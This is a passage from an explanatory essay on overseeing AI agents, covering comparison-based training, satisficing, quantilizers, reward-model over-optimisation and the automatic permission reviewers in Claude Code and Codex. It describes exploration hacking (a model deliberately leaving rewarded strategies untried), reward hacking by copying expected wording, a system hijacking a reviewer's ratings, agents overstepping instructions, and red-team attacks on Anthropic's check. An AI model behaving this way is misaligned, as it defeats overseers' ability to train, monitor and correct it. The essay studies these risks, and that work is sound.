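Collina and colleagues assume that all the models know the same things. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows models to have different information. The guarantee then compares the user's result with what an aligned model could achieve using only the information that all the models share. If only one model knows about plan B, competition doesn't guarantee that the firm will hear about it.

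The second-best-proposer guarantee has a similar limit, although the two models make different assumptions about what agents want. In both, competition forces agents to reveal what a rival could also have supplied. An option that only one agent knows about may stay hidden because no rival can threaten to reveal it.

The sequel also considers many users with different interests. Suppose several firms consult the same group of models. If each developer can make its model respond differently to each firm, every firm can do about as well as it would with an aligned model that had the shared information. This result requires a version of the earlier condition to hold for each firm separately.

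If each developer must offer the same model to everyone, the guarantee can fail. A developer may withhold information because it would lead one firm to an action the developer dislikes, and the other firms then lose that information too. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn almost nothing useful from the models. They prove that this cannot happen if each developer's interests are close to a weighted combination of the users' interests and some further assumptions hold. In survey data, the errors for this stronger condition were about 40% larger than for the weaker one.

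### Training on comparisons

Developers can also use competition during training by comparing a model's proposals with one another. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano defines a function C(a, a′) between −1 and 1. It is positive if the overseer thinks a is better than a′ and negative if a′ is better, so that

C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a).

An overseer who could rate every action reliably could set C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), where V is the rating. Christiano doubts that people can rate actions this reliably. The ratings would have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements but consistent enough to compare with one another. For example, if a small improvement to a plan is worth 0.01 and the overseer's rating of the same plan varies by 0.05 from day to day, the variation can easily hide the improvement. Comparing the two plans directly avoids this problem.

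If the overseer's comparisons are consistent, the best action beats all the others and training favours it. But the comparisons may run in a circle, like the judge's preferences among Bali, Alaska and Hawaii. Suppose a firm compares three suppliers, P, Q and R, and prefers whichever is ahead on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | P | Q | R |
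| Speed | Q | R | P |
| Security | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on cost and security, Q beats R on cost and speed, and R beats P on speed and security. Each supplier loses to another, so none is the best.

Christiano's solution is to treat C as the score in a zero-sum game between two players who each choose an action. If training converges, it converges to the game's minimax equilibrium, a way of choosing, possibly at random, that no opponent can beat on average. In the example, the model picks each supplier a third of the time. Against any fixed supplier, it wins a third of the comparisons, loses a third and ties the rest.

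The probabilities also depend on how strong the overseer's preferences are. Suppose C(P, Q) = 0.6, while C(Q, R) and C(R, P) are both 0.2. The model then picks R 60% of the time and P and Q 20% each. It picks R most often because R is the only supplier that beats P, and P beats Q by a wide margin.

At equilibrium, no option reliably does better than one the model might choose. Suppose a fourth supplier, T, beats P and Q but loses to R, and the overseer reports only who wins. T does at least as well as P against every supplier and also beats P, so the model stops choosing P and picks Q, R and T a third of the time each. If T had beaten only P, the model would have kept to P, Q and R, because T would have lost to them more often than it won.

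This guarantee is weaker than zero regret, because it allows the model to choose Q even though the overseer prefers P in a direct comparison. If the overseer reports only which option is better, the model also gets no information about whether the advantage is small or large. Christiano still thinks the guarantee is enough for most of the uses he has in mind.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a preference model to predict how often people would prefer one answer to another, then train the language model towards a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. The more common approach gives every answer a single score, which can't represent a cycle like P, Q and R. Later methods, such as self-play preference optimisation, compare several answers from the same model and reward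 each by how often it wins.

### Options that nobody generates

Before T appeared, the model chose P a third of the time, and nothing in the comparisons showed that this was a mistake. All the guarantees in this section have the same limit, because the comparisons include only plans that a proposer puts forward. In the earlier example, 0.95 is the best of the 20 options that the two agents had, but the full option set may contain something much better.

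Chance alone may keep a good plan out of training. Suppose a model would propose the plan once in a million attempts, and training compares 100,000 pairs of proposals. The plan then has an 18% chance of coming up at least once.

A model might also deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this "exploration hacking" in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research. Developers would use debate to train the agent and, once it is in use, to judge its work, including whether an action is the right next step.

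The safety case requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. Little improvement from further training shows only that the debaters can't gain from small changes. Two debaters that both avoid mentioning plan B would also stop improving, because neither ever loses to an opponent that mentions it.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that developers can obtain an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the models aren't giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. To look for this evidence, they suggest drawing many samples from a trusted model and checking whether the best of them reveals rewards that the trained model has missed. Developers could also keep one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't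 holding back. They also suggest studying the model's internal workings and testing the methods on models that developers have deliberately trained to avoid certain strategies.

Like any comparison with baseline samples, the first test misses plans that the trusted model can't generate. The second depends on whether the opponent explores. If the opponent is a copy that avoids plan B for the same reason, further training may not reveal plan B. A different model would be a better opponent if it is capable enough to find plan B.

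Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in stating the problem this way, because developers only have to estimate how much reward a model is forgoing, not define or detect hidden intentions. But they say they don't yet know how to get robust exploration guarantees, which they call a major gap in their argument. Their safety case also covers only settings where a few mistakes can't do serious harm, because developers correct the agent by retraining it after it has acted.

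## Whether to settle for an acceptable action

An overseer can approve any action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for this in 1956. He argued that people and organisations can't compare every option, so they set a standard, which he called an aspiration level, and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, can decide on a price and accept the first offer that meets it.

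Settling can be the best policy when looking at more options uses time or other resources. Suppose options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the best one found so far is worth x, looking at one more improves on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. If each look reduces the final payoff by 0.04, looking further stops being worthwhile once x reaches about 0.72, so a searcher should take the first option worth at least that much.

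The house seller sets the standard and also searches for an offer that meets it. When an overseer sets a standard for an AI agent's actions, the agent does the searching, and it doesn't have to stop at the first action that passes. Settling for an acceptable action is safer if the agent stops searching early, and riskier if it continues and chooses the one it ranks highest among all those that pass.

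### When more searching makes the choice worse

The overseer's ratings contain mistakes, so an agent that searches a vast number of actions for the highest-rated one may find the one the overseer overrates most. Suppose one action in 10,000 gets the top rating but is disastrous, with a true value of −100. The overseer rates every other action correctly, between 0 and 1. An agent that draws some number of actions at random and takes the highest-rated one will take a disastrous action whenever it draws one.

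| Actions searched | Chance of finding a disastrous one | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −8.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −63 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | −100 |

A little searching helps a lot, because the best of 10 ordinary actions is much better than a random one. The average value is highest when the agent looks at nine actions, and falls after that. The agent does better still if it settles for the first action rated at least 0.86. It then looks at about seven actions on average, has a 0.07% chance of disaster, and gets an average value of 0.86.

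The agent in this example becomes dangerous only because it is good at finding what the overseer rates highly, not because it wants to deceive anyone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that pursue a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex environment. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but extraordinary competence leads to catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

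### The optimizer's curse

Even small, unintentional errors in an overseer's estimates make the highest-rated action look better than it is. Suppose three plans are all worth nothing, and the overseer's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85. With 30 plans the highest averages about 2.0, and with a million, about 4.9.

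Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that people who take such estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in 2007 when they corrected some of their figures.

This is not by itself a reason to settle. If the overseer is equally unsure about every plan, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the overseer should just expect less from it. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar plans:

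adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and σ is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. Suppose plans like the firm's save $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. An agent estimates that one plan will save $130,000, with a σ of $40,000, and that another will save $100,000, with a σ of $10,000. The adjusted estimates are $66,000 and $90,000, so the firm should choose the second plan, even though its original estimate was lower.

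The adjustment requires the overseer to know how large the errors tend to be. It gives little protection against the disastrous action in the table, which the overseer rates with full confidence and gets wrong by 101.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers run into the same problem when they train a language model to score well with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If they train the language model too much, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

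Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the trained reward model scores highest. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

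The researchers tracked how far the optimised model had moved from the original with a quantity called KL divergence. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to give the answers it now gives. For best-of-n it is roughly log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for 100 samples. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the curve from the earlier work as

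R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β. A model that moves about 7.4 times as far as the best KL divergence would therefore lose everything it had gained. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't cure the problem.

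More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about answers outside them, so the model can gain only by picking out good answers among those they include. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and 300,000 support 4.2. Developers should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M, because letting it grow faster risks over-optimisation.

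Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, with no random errors in the preference data, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the test barely separates the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, which leaves out rare disasters like the one in the table. It supports a limit on optimisation but can't show how often optimisation would find a disaster.

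Some faulty ratings do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Its ranking is still right, so choosing the top answer from a larger sample is still safe. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation selects. In another case from the paper, changing a model's instructions raised the measured match between its explanations and the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

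Better AI judges help less than their test results suggest. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers optimise against them. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. So an overseer who has tested an AI judge on ordinary proposals still doesn't know how well it will judge proposals that an agent has selected to score well.

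### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a form of satisficing that limits the harm from faulty ratings. This kind of agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as those people would ordinarily take. It ranks them by rating, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, the result is a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The ratings direct the agent towards useful actions, and the baseline keeps it away from bizarre ones.

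The guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline, and let h(a) be its hidden harm, which is zero or more. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability D(a)/q and never takes the others. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before, and

expected harm = Σ [probability of a] × h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × h(a) = (1/q) × the baseline's expected harm.

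With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times the baseline's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

In the earlier example, the baseline produces a disaster once in 10,000 actions. The disastrous actions score highest, so they all fall in the top 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of them 1% of the time. A maximiser that searches 100,000 actions almost always picks one. The quantilizer's risk stays at 1% even if it ranks a billion actions.

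That may still be too much for an agent that makes many decisions. The best q for the example is about 0.14, which lowers the risk to 0.07%. This q gives the same result as taking the first action rated at least 0.86, because drawing from the baseline until an action meets that threshold is equivalent to picking at random from all the actions that meet it.

Best-of-n has a similar bound. An agent can choose an action only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single sample. Some of the systems that Kang and colleagues tested pick the best of eight sampled commands, which makes any given command at most eight times as likely at that step as it would be with one sample.

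Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, and all the hidden harm lies in that action, the expected harm exceeds the limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that a common compromise, maximising the rating minus a penalty for unusual actions, can fail in this way because it tends to choose one fixed action. Among methods that stay within the limit, the one with the highest ratings puts as much probability as possible on the top actions, which is what a quantilizer does.

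The guarantee is useful only if the assumptions about harm hold. If no baseline action does hidden harm, the agent can safely take the highest-rated one. Maximising may also be better if there is a known limit to how much harm any action can do. If the ratings hardly differ, imitating the baseline is safer and loses little. Hidden benefits can also offset hidden harms in the baseline's average. If half the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, the average is zero, but a quantilizer could end up with only the harmful ones. When hidden effects can be large in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

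Long tasks are another difficulty. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 steps with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become up to 10^40 (100^20) times as likely as under the baseline. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the factor to 100 but requires a source of ordinary plans to sample from. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated situations and depend heavily on the choice of baseline. It also notes that a satisficing agent might reach its target by building a maximiser. A quantilizer is less likely to do that if the baseline rarely includes such an action.

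An overseer who sees only one proposal can't tell whether the agent drew it at random or picked it on purpose, so someone other than the agent has to make the draw or check it. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a researcher on risk-averse AI who commented on Forethought's newsletter.

### What a bar leaves to the agent

An approval threshold without a random draw gives much weaker protection. Suppose an agent has a million options with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseer approves anything rated at least 0.72. About 280,000 options pass, and the agent can propose whichever it likes. If it prefers whatever is worst for the overseer, it will propose an option worth 0.72, even though others are worth almost 1. A well-chosen threshold still secures half of the best option's value on average, but only if the overseer's ratings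 are accurate.

If 100 of the million options are disastrous but get the top score, they all pass too. A random draw from the passing options would select a disastrous one about once in 2,800 draws, but an agent that happens to prefer one of these can pick it every time.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a guarantee for the random version when some of an agent's reward readings are false. Suppose 100 situations have readings of at least 0.9, but five of those readings are false and the true reward there is zero. An agent that divides its time equally among all 100 gets an average reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An agent that always chooses the situation with the highest reading may get nothing, because that reading may be one of the false ones.

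Raising the bar leaves the agent less freedom but makes misleading actions a larger share of what remains. At a bar of 0.999, about 1,000 ordinary options pass along with the 100 disastrous ones, so one approved option in 11 is disastrous. At 0.9999, half of the approved options are. An overseer who sets a very high bar therefore needs ratings that are reliable at the top of the scale, where over-optimisation does the most damage.

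Small losses also add up. A choice that costs the firm $5 more than necessary is hardly worth reviewing, but an agent that makes 1,000 such choices a day wastes about $1.8 million a year. If each step of a 20-step plan keeps 95% of the value still achievable, the whole plan keeps only 36%.

Users may prefer a less cautious system. Anthropic reports that business users of Claude Code, its coding agent, submit about 25% more code changes when an automatic check replaces permission prompts. These users chose the feature themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways that explain part of the gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that in a quarter of interactive sessions, people had switched the prompts off from the start. An overly strict rule can thus leave users with less protection than a moderate one, because they may turn it off.

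### Christiano's defence of maximising approval

In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano considers a system that takes most of its actions without human involvement. A person reviews a small fraction of its actions in advance, and the system always picks the action this person would rate highest if it came up for review. He grants that approval is only a proxy for good consequences and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The top-rated action might simply be the most persuasive one. In an extreme case, viewing a proposal could compromise the reviewer's computer and give the system control of the ratings.

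He gives four reasons for thinking that this is probably not a fatal problem:

1. The overseer approves actions, not outcomes, so the system can go wrong only through what the overseer misjudges about the action itself.
2. The overseer can get help from AI systems as capable as the one making the proposal, including agents that argue for rival plans.
3. Before reviewing anything, the overseer can have slightly weaker AI systems look for faults in the approval process. This matters most for faults that would do immediate and irreversible damage.
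4. The system's internal steps can also follow the overseer's approval. An overseer would not approve of a step that searches for ways to fool them, even if it would lead to a higher rating.

Christiano could not think of a credible, concrete case in which maximising approval would be especially dangerous. He still said he would be more comfortable with systems that don't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

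The first reason narrows the problem to disastrous actions that the overseer gives the highest rating. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how rare such actions are and how hard the agent searches, and nobody knows either for a real overseer.

The second reason has partial support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic that slowed over-optimisation but also learned to exploit the judge.

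Companies already do something like what the third reason describes, using people and current AI tools to search for faults. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the automatic check in Claude Code, and then strengthened the check. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened check caught about half of those the old one would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. Looking for faults in advance evidently helps, though the check still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks overall, down from 12%.

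The fourth reason matters most to Christiano, who says the biggest open question is whether a system's internal workings can follow approval. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he warns that this would be hard to achieve if developers searched for capable agents by testing their behaviour without understanding how they work inside. An agent that earned high approval in tests might not seek approval elsewhere. He thought people were unlikely to build advanced AI this way. But today's developers train large neural networks on results without approving each internal step, which is closer to the case he worried about than to the one he hoped for.

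### Matching the standard to the action

The more damage a mistake can do, the fewer actions the agent should search. In the example with a disaster worth −100, the best fixed number of actions to search was nine. If the firm could undo the misleading action, reducing the damage to 0.5, the best number would be about 80 and the average value would rise to 0.98. The overseer can therefore compare many options and learn from the results when actions are reversible, but a modest bar and a short search are safer when they are not. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, an agent should sometimes have to consult the real overseer even if it correctly predicts the answer, so that it also asks when its prediction is wrong.

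The overseer can also use both standards at once by setting a limit on harm and comparing benefits only among the actions that pass:

choose a to maximise benefit(a), subject to harm(a) ≤ the limit.

A single score lets an agent make up for a serious risk by claiming an enormous benefit. A separate limit on risk prevents this by ruling the action out before its benefit is considered. If an independent check catches 90% of the disastrous actions in the original example, the best number of actions to search rises from nine to about 30, and the average value rises from 0.81 to 0.94. For the check to be independent, whatever makes an action look beneficial must not also make it look harmless.

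The overseer can also raise the bar as it learns what is possible. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. If the firm sets its bar at $30,000 and then learns from another source that a different plan would save $90,000, it has reason to reject plan A, which saves $50,000. The overseer should lower the bar only on evidence from outside the agent's proposals, since the agent may be withholding good options.

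### What coding agents ask before they act

The permission systems in coding agents check whether an action is acceptable and don't require alternatives. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a particular folder and run local commands. It asks for permission to do anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for Codex's internet access when the company itself uses the agent. The rule allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

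In 2026 both companies introduced automatic reviewers that can take over these decisions from the user. Anthropic made its version the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August. The developers have published these approval rates:

| Who decides | What they decide on | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Single permission requests | 93% in an earlier report, 97% in August 2026 |
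| Claude Code users | Plans | 61% |
| Codex's automatic reviewer | Actions outside the sandbox | 99.1% |
| Codex's sandbox and reviewer together | All actions | 99.93% |

The rates for users and for OpenAI's reviewer aren't comparable, because the Codex figures come from OpenAI's internal use and the reviewer gets only the requests that the sandbox doesn't settle. Most requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they look harder at plans than at commands, though they may reject a plan just because they want a change.

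Anthropic tested users' attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. Still, the decline over a session fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

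Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. More than 20 default rules cover things like destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and skipping review on shared systems. Reading files and editing them inside the project don't need a review, partly because users can check and undo such edits later. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. This removes one way a harmful action could get a high rating.

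Anthropic's published error rates show that a stricter check also blocks more ordinary actions. A fast first check missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. When a second, more careful check reviewed the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

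OpenAI's reviewer is a separate agent that considers the user's intentions, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects of an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which rejects seven. The agent then finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

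A rejection can lead the agent to an option it had passed over. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex must then find a substantially safer path or ask the user. Claude Code also looks for another approach, and it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In both systems, the reviewer checks whether the new proposal is safe and authorised. A first proposal that is safe but wasteful passes, and the user may never hear of a better one.

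Both companies warn against relying on these reviewers alone. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
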